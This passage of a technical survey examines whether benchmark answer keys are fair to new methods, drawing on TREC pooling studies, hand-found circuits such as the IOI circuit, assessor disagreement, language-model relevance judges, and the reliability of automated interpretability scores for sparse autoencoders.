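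Neither situation applies to the comparison between reconstruction error and the other SAE metrics. Reconstruction error and the nearly equivalent explained variance have by far the highest signal-to-noise ratios on the mixed panel. If power were the criterion, researchers would go back to judging SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations, the practice that SAEBench was meant to improve on. Reconstruction error has some value as a metric, because an SAE that reconstructs badly does lose information about the model. But it is weak evidence of whether a person can understand the latents, and Matryoshka SAEs kept concepts apart better than rival designs despite reconstructing slightly worse.

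On the Matryoshka panel, an even simpler measurement, the fraction of latents that are ever active, best separates the four variants. Differences between variants account for 78% of its variance, compared with 39% for reconstruction error and 27% for sae-probes with *k* = 1. But an SAE could keep all its latents active even if none of them corresponded to anything a person could name.

Reconstruction error and sae-probes with *k* = 5 consistently give better scores to different variants, and this conflict is harder to dismiss. Each metric may be correctly measuring a different property, in which case researchers have to decide which property they want. Or one metric may consistently mismeasure the quality of the latents, in which case a more powerful significance test would only make the wrong result look more certain.

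## Checking whether the answer key is fair to new methods

A metric can separate methods reliably and still rank them wrongly because its answer key is incomplete. This is most likely when the key was built partly from the results of earlier methods. A new method that finds something they all missed gets no credit for it and may lose points. Swap rates and significance tests won't reveal the problem, because every task may have the same gap.

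In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees calls a test collection fair if it has no bias against the systems that helped to build it, and reusable if it also has no bias against later systems. Interpretability researchers need reusable benchmarks because they mostly want to score methods developed after the benchmark appeared.

### How pooling builds an answer key

In the earliest test collections, assessors judged every document for every topic. That is impractical with half a million documents, so TREC introduced pooling on a large scale.

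1. Research groups submit their runs.
2. For each topic, the organisers take the top results, often the top 100, from a selection of the runs.
3. They merge these results and delete duplicates. What remains is the pool.
4. An assessor judges every document in the pool without knowing which system found it.
5. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

For TREC-8, in 1999, the organisers pooled the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 of the 129 runs. Assessors made 86,830 judgments for 50 topics. That is about 1,700 per topic, or 0.3% of the collection's 525,000 documents. They found 4,728 relevant documents.

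The last step is a partly false assumption. In a 1998 study, Justin Zobel found that pooling could miss up to half of the relevant documents, but this barely changed the systems' ranking. An answer key can therefore be very incomplete and still work, as long as the missing items don't hurt some kinds of system more than others.

### The leave-out-uniques test

Zobel's test for this kind of harm estimates what would have happened to a system if it had not contributed to the pool.

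1. Pick one contributing run and find the relevant documents that no other run brought into the pool.
2. Delete those documents from the answer key.
3. Score the run with the reduced key and compare the result with its original score.
4. Do the same for every contributing run and average the changes.

In *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) use a stricter version of Zobel's test that deletes everything contributed only by runs from the same research group. Runs from one group overlap heavily, so in Zobel's version, much of what one run contributed stays in the answer key because another run from its group also contributed it.

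| Collection | Average change in score | How researchers treated it |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-5 | 0.5% | Accepted |
| TREC-8 | 0.8% | Accepted |
| TREC-9 web | 1.1% | Accepted |
| TREC-3 | 2.2% | Accepted |
| TREC-8 cross-language | 6.3% | With caution |
| TREC 2001 cross-language | 8.0% | With caution |

The figures for TREC-3 and TREC-5 aren't strictly comparable with the rest because they come from Zobel's milder version and a slightly different form of average precision. Researchers accepted changes of up to 2.2% because a new set of topics or a different assessor can move scores just as much. The cross-language collections did worse because few groups took part in some languages.

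An average can hide a large change in a single run, so Voorhees compares the full rankings with Kendall's tau and also records the most places any run falls. The same two measures can show how well a small key stands in for a full one. A small key can be good enough for one metric but not for another, as Voorhees found with a key built from an average of 300 judgments per topic. When its ranking of the runs was compared with the full collection's, tau was 0.980 for average precision and no run fell more than two places. For precision at 10, tau was 0.937 and one run fell 11 places.

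Tau also doesn't account for statistical significance. Otero, Parapar and Ferro (2023), in *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?*, point out that a reduced key could reproduce the ranking of systems perfectly yet lose every significant difference between them. They recommend counting how many significant differences remain and how many new ones appear. An auditor who has already calculated discriminative power can easily add this check.

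### The AQUAINT collection

The best-known failure of pooling came from a collection that its builders expected to be good. For TREC 2005, they chose 50 topics that had been hard for earlier systems and reused them with AQUAINT, a set of about a million news articles, twice as many documents as in the older collection with the same topics. Fifty varied runs, some made with human help, contributed to the pools. With so many runs, assessors could judge only the top 55 results from each.

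One run, from Sabir Research, searched AQUAINT using the 250 terms that occurred most often in the relevant documents of the older collection, with adjusted weights. Systems usually search mainly for the words in the topic. The run's mean average precision was 0.266, slightly above the median. But of the 2,750 documents it added to the pools, about 405 were relevant documents that no other run had contributed, the highest proportion for any run in TREC's main collections up to then.

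Without those documents in the answer key, the run's score fell 24%, from 0.266 to 0.202. The best run in the pool had the next largest loss, at 12%, and every other run lost 8% or less. The average loss was 3.2%, which would not have caused much alarm by itself.

Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the words in the topic titles. For each topic, they calculated the share of relevant documents that contained each title word and averaged these shares, with an adjustment for rare words. For the title "textile imports", if eight of ten relevant articles contained "textile" and six contained "imports", the result before the adjustment would be 0.7. Across the same 50 topics, the average was 0.588 for the older collection and 0.719 for AQUAINT, and AQUAINT's result was higher on 48 of them.

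Most search systems rank documents with the title words near the top. A larger collection has more such documents, and in AQUAINT they took up most of the first 55 places. Relevant articles that used other words ranked lower, so no assessor saw them. The Sabir run reached some of them because it searched for different words. The figure for title words was 0.530 among the 405 documents that only this run found.

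The two collections also had different assessors and different kinds of documents, which could explain the difference in title words. Buckley and colleagues thought this unlikely, and the 405 documents are direct evidence that the other 49 runs had missed a whole class of relevant articles.

AQUAINT's pools had another warning sign. Assessors found 17% of the pooled documents relevant, compared with about 5% in the older collection, so the systems were probably still finding relevant documents when the pool stopped. An auditor can easily check this percentage, but a high one is only weak evidence of a problem. In TREC-COVID, a collection about the pandemic, almost three quarters of the judged documents were relevant for some topics, and Voorhees reports that the collection still passed tests of stability.

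Looking for missing items gives better evidence. In a small web collection from TREC-8, relevant documents contained title words even more often than in AQUAINT. Buckley and colleagues ran a search like Sabir's on the web collection and had an assessor judge 15 new documents per topic. They found less than one new relevant document per topic, so the collection's answer key was probably close to complete.

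### Gaps that all the contributors share

The leave-out-uniques test revealed the bias in AQUAINT only because one unusual run had contributed to the answer key. If every contributor misses the same documents, removing the documents that only one contributor found changes little, and the key looks fair.

This may have happened with the TREC terabyte collections, which hold 25 million web pages. The average change for the 2005 version was a tolerable 3.9%. But each word in a topic's title appeared in about 90% of the known relevant documents, and most runs had searched with the title alone. Buckley and colleagues believe the key is biased, though they concede that their evidence is circumstantial because no run exposed the bias.

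They also argue that the bias can only hurt new systems, because a relevant document outside the pool counts as irrelevant. If a new system still beats the old ones, researchers can trust the result. But a better system may appear no better than the old ones, and its designers may give up on it.

Removing a whole family of similar systems makes the test more demanding. In September 2026, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues did this with 11 search systems on four benchmarks in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*. Five of the six families were each built on a different embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, and the sixth matched keywords. A language model judged the relevance of every document in each system's top 100 results. For each family in turn, Nelson and colleagues then treated the documents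 that only that family had found as irrelevant and counted how many pairs of systems changed order.

| Benchmark | Pairs that changed order | Largest loss in nDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 0 | 0.008 |

Eleven systems form 55 pairs, so if the counts are totals across all six families, each benchmark had 330 comparisons. Even on TREC-COVID, only about 3% of them reversed. But the effect on the excluded family matters more than the average, and a loss of 0.055 would be enough to hide a useful improvement. The benchmarks also differ, so a clean result on one is weak evidence about another. On Natural Questions, the families mostly found the same documents.

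The same paper reports no reversals on TREC-COVID in another experiment, which added the systems to the pool in 500 random orders. This doesn't conflict with the other result, because here the language model judged each system's documents as soon as the system joined, so every system was scored with a key that covered the documents it had found.

### Old collections and neural search systems

When neural search systems appeared, retrieval researchers could test whether existing answer keys were reusable. Older systems match the words in a query, while neural systems can match meanings, so the neural systems might find relevant documents that a pool of keyword searches had missed.

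Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, simulated this with runs from TREC 2019. They built pools from the top 10 results of either half the traditional runs or half the neural runs, then used each pool to rank the remaining systems. For neural systems only, the table shows the average Kendall's tau between those rankings and the rankings from the full pool. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result.

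| Pool built from | Documents, nDCG at 10 | Documents, reciprocal rank | Passages, nDCG at 10 | Passages, reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional runs | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Neural runs | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

With a traditional pool, reciprocal rank ordered the neural systems no better than chance. This metric depends on a single document, so the score can fall sharply if that document is missing from the key.

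At least part of the neural pools' advantage probably came from their being larger or better, rather than from the type of system that produced them. Each task had 11 traditional runs and 26 or 27 neural ones, so the neural pools drew on more than twice as many runs. They also did better at ranking the traditional passage systems, with a tau of 0.89 for nDCG compared with 0.79 for the traditional pools.

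Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, found a more reassuring result on a real old collection, TREC-8. They ran three neural systems and two keyword baselines on it, then pooled the top 50 results with those of 52 old runs that had never contributed to the answer key. Assessors judged 3,842 new documents and found only 158 (4%) relevant. Adding the new judgments to the key hardly changed the ranking of the 134 runs. Tau between the old and new rankings was 0.993 for average precision and 0.999 for precision at 10.

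TREC-8 had much deeper pools than the simulation and more varied contributors. Some of its runs came from people who had refined their searches by hand, and these runs found 1,131 relevant documents that no other run found. Voorhees and colleagues rebuilt the key without these documents, then added back what the neural runs found, which included fewer than 100 of them. Although the key had lost about a fifth of its contents, the order of the systems by average precision barely changed (tau = 0.98).

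The neural systems in this test were not strong. Two of the three ranked below the keyword baselines because they were trained on a different collection and not tuned for this one. A better system might have found more unjudged relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues consider a seriously unfair result unlikely but acknowledge that only judging the whole collection could rule it out.

Newer collections with shallower pools have had more trouble being fair to new methods. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains that in the first round of TREC-COVID, the organisers pooled only the top seven results from one run per team. *BEIR* (2021) found that only 6.4% of the top ten results from a standard keyword formula were unjudged in TREC-COVID, but that this share varied widely between approaches. It concluded that TREC-COVID's answer key still favoured keyword search.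 On Touché 2020, a collection for finding arguments, more than half of every tested model's top ten results were unjudged. After *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) added the missing judgements, neural systems that compare vectors gained the most.

### Hand-found circuits as answer keys

Circuit researchers also inherit answer keys from earlier work. The best known is for the Mary-and-John task, called indirect object identification (IOI). In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand which parts of GPT-2 small complete these sentences. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words.

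In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used this circuit and others like it to score automatic methods, including their own, ACDC. They counted each connection in the hand-found circuit as correct and every other connection as incorrect. They then varied how many connections a method could include, and plotted the share of correct connections it included against the share of incorrect ones. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing.

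*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) and *IBCircuit* (2026) still score methods in much the same way. *S^3martCirc* (September 2026) reports the percentage of the hand-found IOI circuit that each method recovers and treats a high percentage as a reason to trust a method on tasks without a known answer.

From the start, Conmy and colleagues said they expected the hand-found circuits used as answer keys to include unnecessary connections and miss some important ones. Their version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 connections, and the whole model has more than ten times as many.

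Such a key resembles a pool with a single contributor, and its gaps probably reflect how that contributor worked. Wang and colleagues found the circuit mostly by patching, replacing part of the model's activation and observing how the output changes. ACDC automates this procedure. If patching misses some kind of component, both the key and ACDC's results will omit it, and a different method that finds it will seem to be wrong. This is another form of the title-word problem, although nobody has shown that it distorts the IOI scores.

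The leave-out-uniques test can't show whether an answer key with only one contributor is fair to new methods, because removing that contributor's unique findings would empty the key. An auditor could adapt the test if researchers recorded which experiment had first pointed to each component. The auditor could then delete the components that only one kind of experiment had found and see how much the scores depend on that kind of experiment.

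Hand-found circuits also bring their contributors' errors into the answer key, because the contributors' conclusions are the key. Retrieval pools mostly avoid this problem because an assessor checks each document before it enters the key. If a circuit includes a component that doesn't belong, a new method loses points for leaving it out, and an old method gains points for including it. So Buckley and colleagues' reassurance that errors only count against new systems does not apply to circuits, where a high score may just mean that a method has reproduced the errors in the key.

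*CircuitKIT* (2026) provides evidence that agreement with the IOI answer key and success under intervention are different things. It compares each method's circuit with 15 of the standard IOI heads and measures how well the circuit works when everything outside it is set to zero.

| Method | Share of standard heads found | Faithfulness with the rest set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 0.67 | 0.22 |
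| EAP | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| IBCircuit | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Four of the nine untied pairs of methods have opposite orders in the two columns. The method that found the most standard heads has the second-lowest faithfulness. These results come from one random seed and one circuit size, so the exact order may not hold. ACDC may also be at a disadvantage because it selects connections rather than whole heads. Still, the table does not suggest that a method needs to rediscover the standard circuit to reproduce the behaviour.

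SAEBench's metrics for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have less of this problem, because the labels did not come from the SAEs being compared. But an SAE still gets no credit for finding a real feature that nobody labeled.

### A worked example with ten parts

Suppose a circuit has ten true parts and no method reports a false one. Method P finds six parts and method Q finds five, with four in common. Researchers merge the two sets into an answer key of seven parts. A new method, S, then finds eight true parts, five of which are in the key.

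| Method | Parts found | True recall | Recall under the key | Recall without its own unique parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 0.60 | 0.86 (6 of 7) | 0.80 (4 of 5) |
| Q | 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 (5 of 7) | 0.67 (4 of 6) |
| S | 8 | 0.80 | 0.71 (5 of 7) | – |

S's true score is 0.20 higher than P's, but its score under the key is 0.14 lower. The leave-out-uniques test lowers P's score only from 0.86 to 0.80, a loss of 6.7%. By TREC's standards, that loss would call for caution, but it is far too small to suggest that the best method scores below P under the key.

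The test understates the harm for two reasons. It can delete only parts that are in the key, so it can't account for the three parts that only S found. Deleting P's two unique parts also shrinks the key from seven parts to five, which makes the remaining key easier for P to cover.

Two variations on the test give a clearer warning. The first is to look for changes in rank, as Voorhees does. With P's unique parts deleted, Q covers all of the remaining key and scores 1.0 to P's 0.80, although P is the better method. The second is to calculate precision, the share of a method's reported parts that are in the key, because its denominator doesn't shrink when parts are deleted from the key. P's precision falls from 1 to 0.67 in the test. This is close to the 0.63 that S, a newcomer, scores under the original key even though all its parts are real, so in this case the test gives a good estimate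 of a newcomer's precision.

### Reducing the harm

**Using more varied contributors can help.** Much of the quality of TREC-8's key came from people who searched by hand. AQUAINT also had varied contributors, and their variety made the bias in its key visible but didn't prevent it. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) takes its candidate documents from both keyword and neural searches, and acknowledges that this reduces the bias towards keyword matches without removing it.

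For circuits, benchmark builders could combine patching with methods that learn which connections to keep and methods that trace similar activations. They would need to check each proposed part, because merging the circuits unchecked would also combine the methods' mistakes.

Finding more true items doesn't always make an answer key fairer. Voorhees describes a procedure that kept drawing documents from whichever runs had been most productive so far. For one topic with 324 known relevant documents, a third of the relevant documents it selected came from a single run, at the expense of the other runs. An answer key drawn mostly from one successful circuit method could be unfair in the same way.

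**Judging new items as they appear.** In the ten-part example, researchers could test the three extra parts that S proposes. All three are real, so the key would grow to ten parts, and S would correctly score 0.80 and P 0.60. Nelson and colleagues do the equivalent for search systems, with a language model as the judge. On their four benchmarks, pooling reduced the number of judgments needed by 66% compared with judging each system separately.

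They report that this removed all 19 reversals from their experiment. That was bound to happen, because they had counted the reversals against the same language model's judgments of the full pool. Spearman's rho between the model's rankings and those based on human judgments ranged from 0.69 on TREC-COVID to 0.95 on Natural Questions. The procedure removes the unfairness caused by missing judgments, but not any unfairness in the language model's own judgments.

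Judging only the items that one new system finds could also bias the answer key towards that system. This is one reason Voorhees and colleagues pooled their neural runs with 52 old ones. A new part of a circuit is harder to judge than a document because parts interact. If a backup head takes over when another head fails, disabling either one alone may change little. Mueller and colleagues similarly point out that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together.

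**Metrics that skip unjudged documents.** Another approach is to delete unjudged documents from each system's results before scoring them. Suppose the first result is unjudged, the second and fourth are relevant, the third is irrelevant, and the answer key has no other relevant documents. Ordinary average precision is (1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.50. Without the unjudged document, the relevant ones move up to first and third place, and the score is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

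Skipping unjudged documents works best when judgments are missing at random, which they are not after pooling. Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues note in *Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections* (2010) that the shortened lists give biased results with pooled judgments. In the TREC-8 experiment, 96% of the newly judged documents were irrelevant, so skipping them could easily inflate a new system's score. The problem is more basic for a hand-found circuit, which usually lists only the parts that belong. If an evaluator skips every part outside the list, a method can never produce a false positive. To avoid this, researchers would also have to publish the parts they tested and rejected.

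**Bounds on a score.** An auditor can instead calculate the highest and lowest possible scores. If *x* of the three extra parts that S found are real, S's recall is (5 + *x*)/(7 + *x*) and P's is 6/(7 + *x*).

| Extra parts that are real | Recall of S | Recall of P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

This key can't rank S and P because their order depends entirely on parts that nobody has checked. These bounds assume that the key has no false parts and that no further true parts are missing.

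Bounds are easier to calculate for some metrics than for others. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, contrast metrics that divide by the number of relevant documents, such as average precision, with metrics that only add up what a user sees. Rank-biased precision, for example, assumes that a user moves from each result to the next with probability *p*, and gives rank *i* a weight of (1 − *p*)*p*^(*i*−1). If *p* is 0.8, an unjudged document at rank 1 can add at most 0.2, and everything after rank 20 can add at most 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. Average precision has no such simple limit, because each newly found relevant document also changes the denominator.

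The widest possible range often overstates the uncertainty, since most unjudged items are irrelevant. Carterette and colleagues estimate the probability that each unjudged document is relevant from its similarity to judged documents and the performance of the systems that retrieved it. Suppose a system's top ten results include four relevant documents, three irrelevant ones, and three unjudged ones with a probability of 0.3 each. Its expected precision is (4 + 0.9)/10 = 0.49, with a standard deviation of √(3 × 0.3 × 0.7)/10, or about 0.08. If the interval around the expected precision is still wide after averaging over all topics, the key is not reusable for that system.

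They also suggest reporting the share of a system's results that have judgments. In the ten-part example, this would be 100% for P and 63% for S, which is enough to show that the two recall figures are not equally reliable.

Unlike retrieval researchers, circuit researchers can do without an answer key by intervening on the model. Conmy and colleagues also scored circuits by how closely their output matched the whole model's, and noted that this doesn't depend on earlier work being complete or correct. MIB's main circuit scores are based on the same idea. The organisers of the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition ran every submitted circuit on private test data, so a new method wasn't penalised for finding a different circuit from the one found by hand.

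MIB still relies on answers from earlier work in one place, its other track, which is about finding where a model stores a particular quantity. There, Mueller and colleagues ran their IOI baselines only on the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. Later entrants can propose different heads in the other three models. MIB also includes one model with a deliberately planted circuit, so the full answer for that model is known.

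Interventions introduce their own bias, because the evaluator has to choose what replaces the removed activations. MIB uses activations from a counterfactual sentence. Methods that use the same replacement when searching for a circuit score better, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because the search then resembles the test. For GPT-2 on the IOI task, edge attribution patching had a distance of 0.03 from the model's behaviour when it searched with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with average ones (lower is better). But on the model with the planted circuit, searching with average activations was slightly better, with an area under the curve of 0.78 compared with 0.73.

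Some parts of a circuit work against the right answer. The IOI circuit, for example, contains heads that lower the model's preference for "Mary". *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that MIB's distance measure penalises methods for finding such parts, because including them makes a small circuit perform worse. One team in the competition first included a fixed proportion of the strongest helpful connections, then filled the rest of the circuit by absolute size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports especially good distance scores for that team's submission. The submission had other improvements too, but the score evidently depends partly on how a method assembles its circuit, not just on whether it identifies the important parts.

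An auditor could test for both effects by rescoring the same circuits with average activations instead of counterfactual ones, and with the same rule for choosing connections for every method. If the ranking of the methods changes, the benchmark favours those that resemble its own procedure, much as AQUAINT's key favoured systems that searched for title words.

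## Changing the judge and the examples it sees

An answer key can be complete and still reflect one person's opinions. Retrieval assessors often disagree about which documents are relevant. In automated interpretability, language models write and test the descriptions of latents, so the scores may depend on which model does the work and which texts it reads. An auditor can measure this dependence by changing only the judging:

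1. Keep the methods and their outputs fixed.
2. Change one thing, such as the judge, its instructions or the examples it sees.
3. Compare the methods' average scores before and after the change.
4. Compare the rankings of the methods, using Kendall's tau or a count of reversed pairs.
5. Compare the judgments of individual items, such as documents or latents.

The last three comparisons need to be reported separately. A lenient judge might add 0.1 to every method's score without changing the ranking, and two judges might disagree about a quarter of the documents yet rank the systems almost identically.

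### Human assessors

Voorhees ran this experiment on the TREC-4 collection in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). TREC normally assigns one assessor to each topic, but here two more assessors rejudged up to 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant documents for each of 48 topics. Choosing one of the three assessors for every topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible answer keys, none more correct than the others. Voorhees ranked the runs with a sample of these keys and compared the rankings.

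The assessors disagreed a lot. Overlap is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. The original assessor's overlap with the two others was 0.42 and 0.49. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) explains that even these figures are too high. The two others reread 91% of the documents that the original assessor had called relevant but only 14% of those the original assessor had rejected, so they had little chance to find relevant documents among the rejected ones. The paper estimates overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35 for the whole pool.

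Simple percentage agreement would have hidden the problem. In the same estimates, the original assessor and one of the others agree on 91% of documents, with 4.2% judged relevant by both and 87.0% judged irrelevant by both. But they disagree on 8.8%, more than twice the share that both call relevant.

The rankings were nevertheless very similar. NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, gives an average Kendall's tau of 0.938. At that value, about 16 of the 528 pairs formed by the 33 runs that searched the full collection would be reversed. Results were similar for other metrics, other query sets and other kinds of assessor. In a later test on question answering, described in NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, the average tau between keys with one judge per question was 0.963.

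Disagreement does so little harm because a changed judgment usually affects several systems at once, and the remaining differences tend to average out over the topics. This holds only if the disagreements don't favour one kind of system. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites simulations by Ben Carterette and Ian Soboroff in which conservative assessors left the ranking of systems stable, but liberal assessors, who call too many documents relevant, disrupted it.

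### Neural systems and old opinions

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on a 2019 collection that researchers still use to compare neural search systems. Eight retrieval researchers served as the new assessors, two for each of 43 topics, and graded short passages from 0 to 3.

Overlap with the original grades was only 0.15, partly because matching one of four grades is harder than matching a yes or no. After Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant or irrelevant, overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48. The topics were also queries with no description of what the searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect, and another imagined a medical reader who already knew the conditions and needed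 only the connection between them.

The ranking of systems was again fairly stable. Its tau with the original ranking averaged 0.897 for keys that mixed old and new assessors, and 0.879 for keys from the new assessors alone. Keyword systems mostly kept their ranks, while systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved the most. Runs that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword results fell significantly.

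Parry and colleagues suspect that years of tuning on one collection have fitted some systems to the opinions of its original assessors. They scored their own assessors against the original assessors' grades, as if the new assessors were search systems. The new assessors' averaged grades reached an nDCG at rank 10 of 0.81, and the best systems already reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scores much higher may just be better at predicting what one assessor thought in 2019. SAE designers could run into the same problem if they tune many designs against one fixed scoring model.

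### The dispute over language models as relevance judges

Language models can judge far more documents than people can, and supporters of using them argue that errors on individual documents matter little if the systems still rank in the same order. Nelson and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each grade all 18,870 pooled documents in TREC-COVID. The two models disagreed on 27% of the documents, but their grades produced similar rankings of 11 search systems by nDCG. The rankings had a Spearman's rho of 0.89 and agreed on the order of about 49 of the 55 pairs of systems.

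Comparing scores and rankings separately is also useful here. On average, nDCG was 0.1% to 51% higher with GPT-4.1's judgments than with human judgments, depending on the benchmark. Nelson and colleagues describe the increase as roughly uniform across systems, which would preserve the ranking. But its standard deviation between systems reached 12.8 percentage points on one benchmark, enough to reverse the order of two systems with close scores.

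They also argue that most disagreements with the human ranking are noise. They count 20 of the 27 reversed pairs as noise because each pair's order under the human key changed in more than 5% of resamples of the queries. This definition is generous because it includes pairs whose order held in 94% of resamples.

How much the judge affects the rankings also depends on the metric. *NormasTCU* (2026), which tests language models as judges on a Brazilian Portuguese collection, finds them too lenient. It concludes that their judgments are good enough to rank systems by nDCG or reciprocal rank, but not by precision or recall at rank 10. Asking the model for a rationale made the rankings more stable but did not make it less lenient. Nelson and colleagues also found precision at 10 less stable when they changed the judge.

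Critics worry most about circularity, which arises when the judge and the system it judges use the same model or closely related ones. For example, a system can use a language model to reorder its results before returning them. If the same model then grades those results, the score will be high whether or not the model's relevance judgments are correct, because those judgments already determined the order.

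*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) shows this with the top 60 submissions to a 2024 TREC track. It reordered every system's results with UMBRELA, a language model judge, then scored them with both UMBRELA and human judgments. The two rankings disagreed on 18% of pairs of systems, which corresponds to a tau of 0.64. UMBRELA's scores were also inflated. Human judgments gave the same systems an nDCG of only 0.68 to 0.72. Because those scores are so close together, some of the reversals might have occurred with any second judge.

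The experiment created the circularity on purpose, but *Judging the Judges* (2025) also describes a run in the same track that consistently scored higher under automatic judgments than under manual ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (March 2025) still called the size of such biases largely unquantified. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) has since found that models built for reordering results, when used as judges, rated their own results highest, then those of models from the same family, then all others.

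These findings don't contradict those of Nelson and colleagues. None of their 11 systems used GPT-4.1 to rank its results, so the most direct form of circularity could not occur. A weaker form is harder to rule out, because some systems used an embedding model from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-4.1. On one benchmark, the larger disagreements with human judgments were concentrated among those systems, though that may be a coincidence.

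An auditor can check for favouritism with a small set of human judgments that covers every kind of method. Suppose the language model scores one family of methods 0.15 higher than people do and the other methods 0.10 higher. The shared 0.10 doesn't affect the ranking, but the extra 0.05 gives the first family an unfair advantage.

### Four changes to automated interpretability

In automated interpretability, such effects can enter at both steps, the description and the test. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published an audit that changed several parts of this process one at a time. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active latents in each experiment. They calculated four scores:

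- Simulation: a language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the latent will activate, and the score is the correlation with the true activations. The study describes predictions for each token (a word or part of a word), but the prompt in its appendix asks for one number per text.
- Detection: the model decides which texts activate the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is the closest of the four to SAEBench's metric.
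- Fuzzing: the model decides whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activated the latent.
- Purity: the model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the texts with the strongest activations are the ones that express it.

Four things varied: the corpus (Wikipedia, computer code, or general text from the Pile and C4), the sample of example texts, the explainer model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. Each of the five samples contained 10 texts chosen at random from the 100 that activated the latent most strongly. The explainers were Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini. To vary the wording, a language model paraphrased each description three times. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

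### Measuring agreement on individual latents

Van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, to measure whether the same latents keep the same scores. It is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between latents:

ICC = σ²(between latents) / (σ²(between latents) + σ²(within a latent)).

This is the same idea as the reliability of a benchmark, with latents in place of methods. For *K* draws, the usual estimate is (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*K* − 1)*W*), where *W* is the variance of each latent's scores, averaged across latents, and *B* is *K* times the variance of the latents' average scores. The estimate is negative if the latents' averages differ less than expected from noise alone.

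Their other measure is top-*k* overlap. It takes the *k* highest-scoring latents under each of two conditions and divides the number in both lists by the number in at least one. With *N* latents, the overlap expected by chance is roughly *k*/(2*N* − *k*). The lift is the actual overlap divided by the chance overlap, so a lift of 1 means the two lists agree no more than random lists would.

Suppose five latents have these invented scores.

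| Latent | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The mean is 0.6 on both draws, so the SAE's overall score looks perfectly stable. But *B* is 0.055 and *W* is 0.060, which gives an ICC of −0.04. The top two latents are 1 and 2 on one draw and 2 and 4 on the other, an overlap of 1/3. The overlap expected by chance is about 1/4, so the lift is only 1.3.

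### What changed the scores

Each cell in the next table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values of 0.75 or more as good and values below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
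| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation scores barely depend on how the description is worded, which suggests that the scoring model responds to the description's meaning. But when the examples are redrawn, a latent's old simulation score barely predicts its new one. Top-ten lists are also much more stable under paraphrase than under redrawing. For simulation on Pythia, their lift is 28 under paraphrase and 0.8 under redrawing.

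Fuzzing is unreliable even under paraphrase. Its average score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, barely above chance, so there may have been few real differences between latents to measure.

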